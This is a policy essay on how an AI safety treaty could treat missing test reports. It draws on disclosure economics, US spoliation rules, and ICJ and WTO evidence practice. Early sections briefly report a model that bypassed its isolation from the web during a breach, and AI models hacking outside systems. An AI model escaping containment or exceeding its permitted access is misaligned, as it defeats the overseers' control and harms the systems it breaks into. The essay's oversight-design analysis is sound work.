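# Adverse-Inference Rules and Mandatory Reporting Templates in AI Treaty Design

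## Why silence about an AI safety test is ambiguous

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could require each member state to report how the AI models built on its territory perform in safety tests. It would then need a way to handle missing or incomplete reports, which adverse-inference rules and mandatory reporting templates can settle in advance. To draw an adverse inference is to conclude, from a party's failure to produce evidence, that the evidence would have hurt that party. Courts do this when litigants withhold documents. A reporting template is a fixed form with a field for everything the state has to disclose, so that an omission leaves a visible blank.

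### The test and its distrustful reader

A behavioural safety test measures what a model does, whatever its developers intended. Testers give the model a task or put it in a situation, record its answers and actions, and score them against a criterion chosen beforehand. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Others look for bad conduct, such as leaving the closed environment in which the testers have placed the model. Such conduct has already occurred. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model behind a breach of the company Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web.

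The unit of reporting is the test run, which is one execution of a defined safety test on one identified version of an AI model. For each run, a state could report the version, the test, the conditions (such as whether the model had internet access) and the score. It could also disclose the run but withhold the score, or not report the run at all.

Suppose two states that don't trust each other have agreed not to deploy models that fail certain tests. Each bears part of the risk from the other's models, because a model that escapes control can cause harm across borders. Each also suspects that the other would deploy a failed model if it thought nobody would find out. Testing is hard to observe from outside, since a missile launch shows up on radar but a test run looks like any other work in a data centre. Bad news can also stay inside a company for months. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns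 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings well before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

A state may file nothing about a model for several reasons. It may have run the test and disliked the score, or never run the test. It may have a good score and keep it secret because the details would reveal how capable the model is. Or an official may have missed the deadline. These reasons call for very different responses, but a rival state cannot tell them apart.

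### The argument that silence gives itself away

Economists studied a simpler version of this problem in 1981, and their first answer was that silence needn't be ambiguous. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds between zero and 100 apples. They know that the seller knows the number, and he can't lie about it, but he can stay silent. If he does, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they hear, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

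The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose the score is a whole number from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), all equally likely, and the state wants its rival to believe the score is as high as possible. The rival knows that the state ran the test. If states stayed silent whatever their score, the rival would read silence as the average, 3, so a state with a 4 or a 5 would do better by disclosing. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a state with a 3 would disclose too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a state with a 2 would also disclose, and the rival would read silence as a 1. Economists call this process unraveling. Those with better-than-average information disclose it, until only those with the worst stay silent. These rounds are steps in an argument and take no time, so a rival who can follow them reads silence as a 1 immediately.

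In Grossman's model, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. If the same held between states, a short treaty banning false reports would be enough, because rivals would assume the worst about anything a state left out.

But the argument depends heavily on its conditions. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. When communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most flattering data and withholds the rest. A state does the same when it runs a test twenty times and files the best result, and a rival who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell that result from an honest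 single run.

### How untested models give cover

Between states, the condition most likely to fail is that whoever interprets the silence knows the silent party has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, the manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it, so an informed manager with bad news can pass for an uninformed one. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, write that this uncertainty makes silence "indistinguishable from ignorance".

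In the five-score example, now assume there is an even chance that the state ran no test. An untested model would have scored 3 on average. Anyone estimating a silent state's score has to include that possibility, which keeps the estimate from falling as far. The table shows the same rounds as before, with and without this doubt.

| Scores a tested state would still hide | Value of silence if the state certainly ran the test | Value of silence if there is an even chance it ran none |
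|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.57 |
| 1 only | 1 | 2.67 |

In the right-hand column, the process stops at the third row. There, the silent cases are the half with no test, worth 3 each, and the two tenths in which a tested state hides a 1 or a 2. Their weighted average is (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7, or about 2.57. A state with a 3 still gains by disclosing. A state with a 2 would lose more than half a point by disclosing, and a state with a 1 would lose even more, so both stay silent.

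Of every seven such silences, on average five come from states that never ran the test and two from states hiding a bad score. Testing all seven models would, on average, give two scores of 1, two of 2, and one each of 3, 4 and 5. A rival who assumes every silence hides a bad score is therefore wrong five times in seven, while a rival who ignores every silence misses two bad results.

Any doubt about whether a test took place is enough to keep the worst score hidden, and that is the score the rival most needs to know. If the chance that no test took place is above one in six, the 2s stay hidden along with the 1s. At one in ten, the 2s are disclosed, but the 1s stay hidden because silence is still worth about 1.71, more than a disclosed 1.

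### Costs, naive readers and mixed motives

Doubt about whether a test took place is the main obstacle, but economists have found others. One is that disclosure can hurt the state that makes it, which may have to let outsiders verify the result or may reveal how its testers work. If disclosing takes 0.6 points off the state's payoff in the example where it certainly ran the test, the rounds stop early, when the score inferred from silence has fallen to 1.5. A state with a 2 would net only 1.4 by disclosing, so it stays silent. Shrestha and colleagues find a similar pattern for the age of information, meaning how recent an observation is. When certifying that age lowers the holder's payoff, only holders of fresh observations certify. Developers update AI models often, so a state whose last test concerned an older version has a comparable reason to leave the date vague.

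Recent work treats costs and doubt as one phenomenon. In October 2026 Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, proposed a model in which the informed party faces a cost of disclosure that it knows and the reader can only guess at. It discloses when the value of its news, x, minus the cost, c, is at least the value of silence, P. Silence in turn is worth the average of whatever stays hidden:

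P = E(x | x < P + c)

If everyone faces the same cost, this is the standard model of costly disclosure. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it becomes Dye's model, because having no result to disclose is equivalent to facing an infinite disclosure cost. The 2.57 above solves this equation.

Bertomeu and colleagues also show that a positive disclosure cost does not always produce strategic silence, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, everyone may still disclose despite a moderate cost, because those with merely poor news don't want silence to be read as a sign of disaster. This could well apply to AI, where the worst result that silence might conceal is very bad. Their data, though, are earnings forecasts by company managers. These forecasts include a lot of bad news, which is hard to explain with fixed-cost models, and the estimated costs are high on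 average and vary widely between firms. It is unknown whether governments behave like these managers.

Naive readers are another obstacle. If the rival never gets past the first round of reasoning and keeps reading silence as a 3, states with a 1 or a 2 can hide their results without penalty. This seems the least worrying problem between hostile governments, which are more inclined to suspect too much than too little.

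It may also be unclear what the silent state wants others to believe. Grossman and Milgrom assume that the informed party always wants to push the reader's beliefs in one direction. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, examine cases in which the discloser gains nothing from full disclosure. For example, a buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a good then has to pay that much. In such cases unraveling isn't inevitable, and anything from full disclosure to none can be an equilibrium. A state may be in the buyer's position. If it proves that its best model can't break into foreign networks, it reassures a rival about safety but also reveals that the rival has less to fear from it. For some tests, therefore, a rival can't tell whether a silent state is hiding a high score or a low one.

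### Three devices and two rules

Treaty designers have three devices for taking the ambiguity out of silence, and each works on a different part of the problem.

An adverse presumption is a rule that treats missing evidence as unfavourable unless the silent party shows otherwise. The parties to a treaty agree on it before any case exists, whereas a judge draws an adverse inference after looking at a particular case. A treaty can set the consequences of silence, though not what a rival believes. For instance, it can count a model with no reported score as a model that failed. In the example, silence then counts as a 1, so any state with a 2 or better gains by reporting, however likely it is that other silent states ran no test.

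The reporting template addresses this ambiguity by requiring an entry in every field for every test run. A state with nothing to declare must file a nil report stating that, rather than file nothing. Where a field has no value, the state enters a reason code, such as "not tested" or "confidential". A state with a bad score can therefore no longer pass as untested by staying silent; it has to leave a conspicuous blank or enter something false. The aim is to make declarations complete, which is separate from making them accurate. No form can guarantee completeness on its own, because a state that omits an entire test run leaves no blank field to reveal the omission.

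The penalty is meant to deter omission. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for penalties in their model by letting the cost of disclosure drop below zero. The deterrent depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the detection probability, ρ, the chance that someone discovers the omission. In the example, concealment becomes more attractive as more of the tested states disclose their scores, because silence increasingly means "no test" and its value rises back towards 3. A state with a score of 1 would then gain two points by hiding it, so the expected penalty must be worth at least two points to get the last bad score disclosed.

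A treaty could use either of two rules to decide when a state's silence counts against it. Under a concealment rule, silence counts only once somebody has shown that the state ran a test and withheld the result. Under a missing-report rule, silence counts whenever a required result is absent, whether or not anyone ran a test. A missing-report rule would apply to all seven silences above, including those of the five states that had nothing to hide. A concealment rule could apply only to the two with a hidden score, and only if someone can prove that the tests took place, which is hard for an outsider to see. Under a concealment rule, silence would also not count against a state that never tests, so the choice of rule affects how much testing states will do.

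### Where things stand in late 2026

Current commitments fall far short of this. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact with the US administration. Deutscher lists its four commitments as internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the auditor's reports. None of them covers a missing result, and the final reader of the reports is the company's own board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets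 deadline for external auditor*). An earlier voluntary framework, which came out of an August meeting between the government and leading AI companies, is even harder for a foreign state to rely on because Washington has kept its contents private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office proposes an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four guardrails would have developers be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", and another would let independent experts check how developers manage the risks. In a letter summarised in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, which is drafting international standards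 for discussion, concedes that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The Compact's published outline does not specify what other governments may conclude when a developer or state reports nothing.

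## How courts treat destroyed or withheld evidence

For at least three centuries, courts have had to decide what to infer from missing evidence. The American federal courts are an especially useful guide for treaty drafters because they have tried both a lenient and a strict test. Until 2015, some of them would presume that evidence a party had lost through carelessness was unfavorable to that party. For electronic records, they now presume this only with proof that the party meant to keep the evidence from its opponent.

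### The goldsmith and the missing jewel

In *Armory v Delamirie*, which the English Court of King's Bench decided in 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence for the jewel. When the boy refused and asked for it back, the apprentice gave him the socket without the stones.

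The boy sued. Nobody could examine the stones, so members of the trade testified to the value of a jewel "of the finest water" that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jurors that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality, they should award that sum, which they did.

The socket works like the box in Grossman's example of the apple seller. It limits how valuable the jewel could have been, and within that limit the jury assumed whatever was worst for the goldsmith. Grossman's buyer assumes the worst because she has worked out why the seller is silent, whereas the jury did so because the judge told it to. The award probably overestimated the jewel's value, since most jewels aren't of the finest quality. The judge's instruction was an early adverse presumption, because it made the goldsmith bear the uncertainty he had created and could have reduced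 at any time by producing the stones.

The case was also easy because the court knew that the jewel existed, that the shop had had it, and that the apprentice had removed the stones on purpose. Modern courts rarely know this much, so they consider separately whether a party had a duty to preserve the evidence, whether the evidence was lost, whether it was relevant, and whether the party had a culpable state of mind.

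### Duty and loss

Spoliation is the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In American federal courts, that duty begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, so a judge may have to decide years later when a company should have expected one. Rule 37(e) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, which took its present form in 2015, covers lost electronic records and relies on this older duty. The committee that drafted it warned judges against hindsight. It added that violating a separate record-keeping requirement, such as a regulation, doesn't by itself prove that a party breached its duty to keep evidence for the lawsuit.

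On December 3, 2026, the US Attorney General told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did and what people told it to do. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memorandum requires no particular record-keeping. In private litigation, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* that The New York Times and other publishers have asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI, which they accuse of deleting logs of ChatGPT conversations.

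Rule 37(e) applies to lost information only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and nobody can restore or replace it. A court therefore cannot use the rule to sanction a company that took reasonable steps to protect its files but lost them in a flood or a cyberattack. It also cannot impose sanctions under the rule if a copy turns up elsewhere. Joseph (2015), in *Rule 37(e)*, points out that the exception for surviving copies protects even someone who wiped the files on purpose, though a judge may have other powers to punish the attempt.

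Withholding is a separate matter because the party still has the evidence. The committee left judges free to give juries the traditional instruction about evidence that a party has but doesn't present. A state that has a bad test score and doesn't disclose it is withholding evidence. If the state had a duty to keep the logs of the test run and deletes them, it has committed spoliation.

### Relevance

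The party asking for an adverse inference must offer some evidence that the missing material would have supported its case. Courts avoid setting this requirement too high, because a strict requirement would let a party benefit from destroying evidence so thoroughly that nobody knew what it contained.

The difficulty is clear from *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp.*, which the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided in 2002. The two companies had sued each other for breach of contract over events in late 1998. Residential Funding said it couldn't retrieve its e-mails for the last three months of that year from its backup tapes. It missed a deadline set by the judge, and DeGeorge received the tapes three days before the trial was due to start. Within four days, DeGeorge's technicians had found 950,000 e-mails from November and December.

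They printed 4,000 of these e-mails before time ran out. Thirty were relevant to the case, and none of those seemed to damage Residential Funding. DeGeorge still asked the judge to instruct the jury to presume that the unproduced e-mails would have disproved Residential Funding's case. Judging by that small sample, the presumption would have been wrong, although Residential Funding's evasiveness had made it look reasonable.

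The judge refused, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million. The appeals court overturned the refusal and sent the matter back for a new hearing on sanctions. It held that a party's state of mind can help prove relevance. If a company destroys documents in bad faith, a jury may conclude from that alone that they would have hurt its case, because people don't usually take the trouble to destroy harmless ones.

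### Carelessness or intent

The more influential part of *Residential Funding* was its ruling that ordinary negligence could justify an adverse inference. The court reasoned that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". Losing evidence harms a party equally whether the other side shredded it or mislaid it. According to Joseph, four other federal appeals courts had also accepted negligence in at least some circumstances, while the rest had not.

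Under Rule 37(e), a court may no longer presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party just because that party lost them carelessly. It must find an "intent to deprive", meaning that the party wanted to keep its opponent from using the information in the lawsuit. The committee gave two reasons for the rule. First, records lost by accident may have favoured either side, so presuming that they were harmful could give the opponent an advantage that the records themselves would not have. Second, courts in different parts of the country applied different standards, and companies were spending too much on keeping everything for fear of severe sanctions.

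The committee asked what the missing evidence probably contained, whereas the *Residential Funding* court asked who should bear the consequences when nobody can tell. The committee was surely right that negligence is a poor guide to the contents. A treaty could reasonably adopt the court's answer, but it should then describe its presumption as a way of allocating risk, not as evidence about the missing test.

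The strict test doesn't cover physical evidence, for which courts may still act on negligence. Joseph cites a suit against General Motors over an allegedly defective car. The plaintiff had failed to preserve the car, perhaps only through carelessness, and an appeals court threw out the suit because the company could not defend itself without examining the car. State courts may also set their own standards. Delaware's version of the rule also allows the presumption for reckless loss, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026) notes.

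### How judges have applied the test

Courts were slow to adopt the new standard. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of the early cases, counted over 60 decisions that ignored the rule, often without explanation. The Second Circuit continued to refer to its old standard for lost electronic records until February 2025, when it settled the matter in *Hoffer v. Tellone*.

Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using excessive force when they arrested him. One officer testified that he had fired his taser twice, that each use generates a video, and that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log listed only one use during the arrest. The trial judge was not convinced that the first video had existed or that anyone had destroyed it to hurt Hoffer's case, and refused to instruct the jury on an adverse inference. The Second Circuit agreed. It held that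 the instruction requires intent to deprive the opponent of the evidence, not just knowing deletion, but that a party need only show that this intent was more likely than not.

Judges can infer intent without a confession. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, lists the circumstances they infer it from, including the timing and method of the deletion, the survival of some records but not others, and the lack of a credible explanation. A gap in an otherwise full record is particularly suspicious. In one case described in JD Supra's *Get in the Preservation Game*, two people's texts to each other covered the periods before and after one of them lost his job but not the days around the firing. The court said it would have to ignore common sense to believe they had exchanged none during those days. A state that reported every test run on a model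 except those from the month before its release would invite the same suspicion.

More often, the proof of intent falls short. In a 2023 case that Allman cites, the judge found it "just as likely" that a company had approved a deletion through inattention. In another case, a woman who sued Washington's transit agency after a fall couldn't show why its inspection reports were missing. The court said the agency's conduct was troubling, but found no evidence of intent and put off its decision on an adverse inference (EDRM, in *Plaintiff Raised a Troubling Spoliation Issue, But Did Not Surmount All Hurdles*).

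Allman's earlier article, *Informing Juries About Spoliation of Electronic Evidence After Amended Rule 37(e)* (2021), cites a 2019 estimate that courts had denied severe sanctions, wholly or partly, in about 82% of cases. That figure doesn't separate parties who had done nothing wrong from those who escaped severe sanctions despite misconduct. Allman, a former corporate general counsel who campaigned for a new rule, regards the intent requirement as a success, though parties who have lost access to evidence may disagree.

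### Remedies, from mild to severe

A court that finds intent must still choose a remedy. The table ranks the main remedies by severity and gives a rough equivalent of each for a missing test result.

| Remedy | Effect in court | Equivalent under an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive inference | The jury may conclude that the lost evidence was unfavourable | Other states may count silence as evidence of a bad score |
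| Mandatory inference | The jury must treat the lost evidence as unfavourable, then weigh it with everything else | The treaty body must count silence as evidence of a bad score, then weigh it with everything else |
| Shifted burden of proof | The silent party loses the point unless it proves the opposite | The model counts as failed unless the state shows that it passed |
| Default judgment | The silent party loses without a trial on the merits | The model counts as failed, whatever the state shows later |

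Even the mildest of these can sway a verdict. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, the judge gave a permissive instruction under the old negligence standard, telling jurors that they were free to infer that lost e-mails would have hurt the bank. They awarded about $29 million, and the judge later said that she had "no doubt" that her instruction was largely responsible.

*Armory* shifted the burden, and *GN Netcom v. Plantronics* did so more narrowly. After a Plantronics executive deleted a large volume of e-mail in bad faith, the court made the company prove that the missing messages were irrelevant and imposed a $3 million penalty.

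Judges punish only the worst misconduct by entering default judgment against a defendant or dismissing a plaintiff's suit. One court entered a default against a company that had deceived both its opponent and the judge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a suit because the plaintiff had selectively deleted messages while keeping others from the same period (Sidley). But intentional misconduct doesn't automatically lead to either sanction. In the summer of 2026, a federal court in Illinois found that an insurer had intentionally failed to preserve e-mails and underwriting records. The court ordered an adverse-inference instruction and made the insurer pay legal fees, but declined to strike out its defences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026).

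When a party loses evidence through carelessness rather than intent, a court can still repair some of the damage. It can, for instance, let the jury hear about the loss or stop the party from using related evidence. One judge barred testimony about what witnesses had seen on a missing stretch of videotape. A treaty could similarly stop a state from citing a model's other test scores as proof that the model is safe while a required score is missing, which would avoid the need to guess what the missing score was.

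### What the evidence warrants and what a rule imposes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far these remedies can depart from a fair estimate. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a state's test produced a bad result. It expects the state to stay silent with probability 0.9 if so, and with probability 0.4 otherwise. After silence, the probability of a bad result is:

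(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49

States are more than twice as likely to stay silent after a bad result as otherwise, but the rival should still put the chance that a silent state had a bad result at slightly under half. Out of 100 such states, 55 would be silent, and 27 of those would be hiding a bad result. A conclusive presumption, which no later evidence can overturn, sets the probability of a bad result to 1 for all 55 and is wrong about the other 28.

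The committee's point about negligence follows from the same formula. If a negligent state is as likely to lose a good result as a bad one, the two probabilities of silence are equal and the estimate stays at 0.3. Proof of intent raises the estimate. If a state with nothing to hide would deliberately destroy its records only one time in twenty, its probability of silence falls from 0.4 to 0.05 and the estimate rises to 0.89.

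A presumption can also make silence more informative. Once silence counts against a state, states with good results have a reason to publish them. If their probability of silence fell from 0.4 to 0.1 while states with bad results behaved as before, a silent state would have a bad result with probability 0.79. The rule would then be wrong about roughly one silent state in five, and most of those would be states that couldn't report.

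A treaty body doesn't need certainty to act. If releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the body should hold a model back whenever the probability of a bad result is above one in eleven. A probability of 0.49 is far above that, and so was the original 0.3. The body therefore has good reason to keep an unreported model out of use, but these numbers are a poor reason to announce that the state has hidden a failed test, since that is probably untrue. Shifting the burden of proof works better here than a default judgment, because it keeps the model out of use only until the state shows that the model passed.

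### What carries over to states

Some of this doctrine would work better in a treaty than in court. A treaty can specify which records a state must keep and from what date, so nobody has to argue about when a dispute became foreseeable. The order of steps in Rule 37(e) is also worth copying, because a court tries to replace lost evidence before it considers sanctions. Safety test results are often easier to replace than an e-mail, because someone can run the test again if the state has kept the exact version of the model.

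Excessive preservation also seems less of a worry under a treaty. A company that fears a lawsuit may have to keep years of messages on every subject, but a treaty could limit the duty to records of defined tests. The greater danger is that states would test less to avoid creating those records.

Much of the evidence would belong to private developers. American courts partly address this problem through the concept of control. Joseph describes a company that was held responsible for records held by another firm because it had a contractual right to obtain them. A treaty could likewise hold a state responsible for its developers' records, but only if the state has the legal power to demand them.

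The court procedures that support the doctrine are much harder to reproduce. Litigants have discovery, which lets each side obtain the other's documents before trial. DeGeorge learned that the e-mails existed by obtaining the tapes and searching them itself, and no government will hand a rival the backups from its AI laboratories on request. Litigants also have a judge who can set deadlines, question witnesses under oath and enforce a default judgment. States have no such judge, and international tribunals have had to develop their own practice. English courts expect public authorities to litigate with their cards "face up", as LAG's *Desert island judgments* puts it in a discussion of *Armory*, but the authorities owe that duty to their own state's courts.

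Proof of intent would be the hardest part to transfer to a treaty. American judges can examine deletion logs and hear sworn testimony, and they still often find too little evidence of intent. A foreign government would usually have neither the logs nor the testimony. If a treaty adopted the "intent to deprive" test, a state could lose its records and blame a server failure, and its rivals would have little chance of proving otherwise. Under a negligence test, rivals would still need to know how the records disappeared. Putting the burden on the state that had the records, as the court did with the goldsmith, would be more workable. The state could meet that burden by producing the result or allowing a new test.

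## How international rules count silence against a state

Governments already have three kinds of rules for missing evidence from abroad. Judges at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, may draw an inference from a refusal to produce evidence, but need not. Anti-dumping officials may replace a missing figure with one that is worse for the company that withheld it. Climate rules set the replacement number, or a formula for it, in advance, which leaves the least room for judgment.

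### The ICJ's formal note

Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute allows the Court to call on a state to produce any document, even before the hearings begin. If the state refuses, the article requires only that the Court take "formal note" of the refusal. *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court* (Tomka and Proulx, 2015) cites several cases in which the Court has used this power. The Statute does not define how much weight a formal note carries as evidence, so the judges decide that case by case.

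In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in October 1946 in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, with heavy loss of life. Albania replied that the ships had violated its sovereignty. A British document suggested that the crews had used the voyage to study Albania's coastal defences, and it referred to naval orders called XCU. The Court asked for the orders, but Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges declined to infer anything from the refusal beyond what the ships' actual conduct supported, and they held that the voyage had been lawful.

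The judges were more willing to draw inferences against Albania. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines, so Britain had to show that Albania at least knew about them. In the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the judges reasoned that a state's exclusive control over its territory often leaves the victim unable to find direct proof, so the victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge and held Albania liable for compensation, as The Spectator (1949) reported that week.

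In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed inferences against Albania because the evidence was in territory under Albania's exclusive control. This did not depend on any refusal to hand over a document. A state also has exclusive control over the territory where its data centres stand, so a rival could invoke the same principle about AI tests. But the Court also said that control of territory doesn't shift the burden of proof, and it gave special weight to indirect evidence that leads "logically to a single conclusion". Silence about a safety test rarely leads to a single conclusion, because the state may never have run the test.

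### Requests that courts chose not to make

In *Bosnia v Serbia*, which the ICJ decided in 2007, Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which Yugoslavia had set up in 1992. Prosecutors at a separate UN war-crimes tribunal had obtained them after two years of talks, court orders and diplomatic pressure. Lawyers quoted in a press report on memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* said Belgrade openly told that tribunal it wanted passages removed to keep them from harming its case at the ICJ.

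Bosnia had only the edited version and asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce the rest, but the Court did not. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, said the judges had told his team there was already enough evidence, according to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*. The Court later found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia committed it or was complicit in it.

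*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* argues that the Court should have demanded unedited copies and, if Serbia refused, inferred more freely from the evidence it had. This objection exposes a weakness in Article 49. A court can note a refusal only if it has asked for the document, so it can avoid deciding what a refusal would mean by not asking.

Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, finds that the Court is generally most restrained about evidence when the stakes are high, to protect the interests of the states before it. Accusing a state of hiding a dangerous test result would probably be a high-stakes case too.

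The World Trade Organization (WTO) has shown similar restraint. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of the financing behind one sale to an American airline. Canada refused, saying that the panel's procedures did not protect business secrets well enough, and the panel drew no inference. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer such requests and that panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal. Its members said they might well have drawn one themselves, but they let the decision stand because declining to draw an inference was within the panel's discretion.

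A state has little reason to hand over a damaging document when a tribunal can choose whether to draw an inference from its refusal. Britain and Canada both refused to produce evidence, and neither lost the disputed point as a result. States seldom need to rebut an inference, but they can do so by producing the document or offering other evidence.

Discretion also has benefits, as *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) illustrates. Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had denied a Guinean citizen his legal rights. The ICJ said that Guinea didn't have to prove that something had not happened, since a public authority can usually produce records showing that it followed the proper procedure. But the Court would not treat every missing record as proof of a violation. In the passage that Tomka and Proulx quote, it made the inference depend on whether the duty normally generates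 paperwork and on how much time has passed. A treaty that required a written entry for each test run would therefore strengthen any inference from a missing entry.

### Replacing missing facts with worse ones

Trade law attaches firmer consequences to silence in anti-dumping cases. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its price at home or less than it costs to make. The importing country may impose a duty to offset the difference, known as the dumping margin. To calculate the margin, officials need price and cost data from the exporter, which is in another country. *Striking a Balance* (2018) points out that the US Department of Commerce has no power to subpoena this information, so the department uses adverse inferences to deter companies from withholding it. An AI treaty body would probably also lack the power to compel disclosure of the information it needs.

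Under Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, officials may decide on the basis of "the facts available" if a company refuses access to necessary information, fails to provide it within a reasonable period or significantly impedes the investigation. Annex II requires officials to specify in detail what they need and warn the company what will happen if it doesn't answer. They may not disregard an imperfect answer from a company that did its best, and they must give reasons for rejecting evidence. They must take special care with secondary sources, such as the complaint from their own industry, and cross-check them where practicable. Annex II also states that a company that withholds information could get a "less favourable" result than if it had cooperated.

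US law lets the US Department of Commerce choose "adverse facts available", such as a high rate from an earlier case, if it finds that a company has not cooperated to the best of its ability. *Habas Sinai ve Tibbi Gazlar v. United States* (2021), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, describes a subsidy investigation in which Commerce used a rate of 14.01% from a 1986 case about a Turkish tax rebate. American courts have often accepted the practice. In *Essar Steel, Ltd. v. United States* (2012, via Justia), the same appeals court upheld adverse facts against an Indian steelmaker that had not done its best to answer questions about a state subsidy programme.

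Commerce has given two justifications for choosing the highest available margin. The WTO Appellate Body quoted both in *United States* (2017). The first is that the highest earlier margin is the best evidence of the current one, because a company that knew the rule and had a lower margin would have proved it. Grossman's apple buyer reasons the same way. The second is that the margin must be high enough to induce companies to answer. These justifications can support different margins, since the rate that best deters silence may be well above any realistic estimate of the company's actual margin.

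### What the trade judges allowed

The Appellate Body issued its main ruling on cooperation in 2001, in a dispute between Japan and the United States over hot-rolled steel. The US Commerce Department had asked Nippon Steel for a factor to convert theoretical weights, calculated from a product's dimensions, into actual ones. The company said it could not calculate one. While preparing for an inspection, it discovered that one of its factories kept the actual weights in a separate database, and it submitted the factor two weeks before the inspection. Commerce rejected the factor as late and used figures that raised the company's dumping margin.

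The WTO Appellate Body agreed that officials need deadlines, but held that Commerce couldn't reject the figures solely because a deadline had passed. Commerce also had to consider how late they were, how hard they had been to obtain, whether it could verify them and whether accepting them would delay the investigation.

The US Commerce Department wanted the resale prices of a Californian joint venture that Kawasaki Steel half owned. The venture was also petitioning for duties on Japanese steel, and it refused to give Kawasaki the data. Kawasaki wrote to it five times and repeatedly told Commerce about the difficulty. Commerce never asked the venture for the data, and then applied adverse facts on the ground that Kawasaki had not made "every effort". The Appellate Body ruled against the United States. It described cooperation as a two-way process and said that a party may cooperate fully without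 obtaining what officials want. A government whose AI developer relies on a foreign partner for testing could easily find itself in Kawasaki's position.

The WTO's index of rulings on Annex II describes a similar outcome in a Korean case. A panel found that Commerce had neither addressed the reporting difficulties Hyundai Steel raised nor given it meaningful guidance on what to submit. Because Commerce had not specified its request properly, it had no right to use facts available on that point. The United States appealed in 2021, but by then the Appellate Body had no members.

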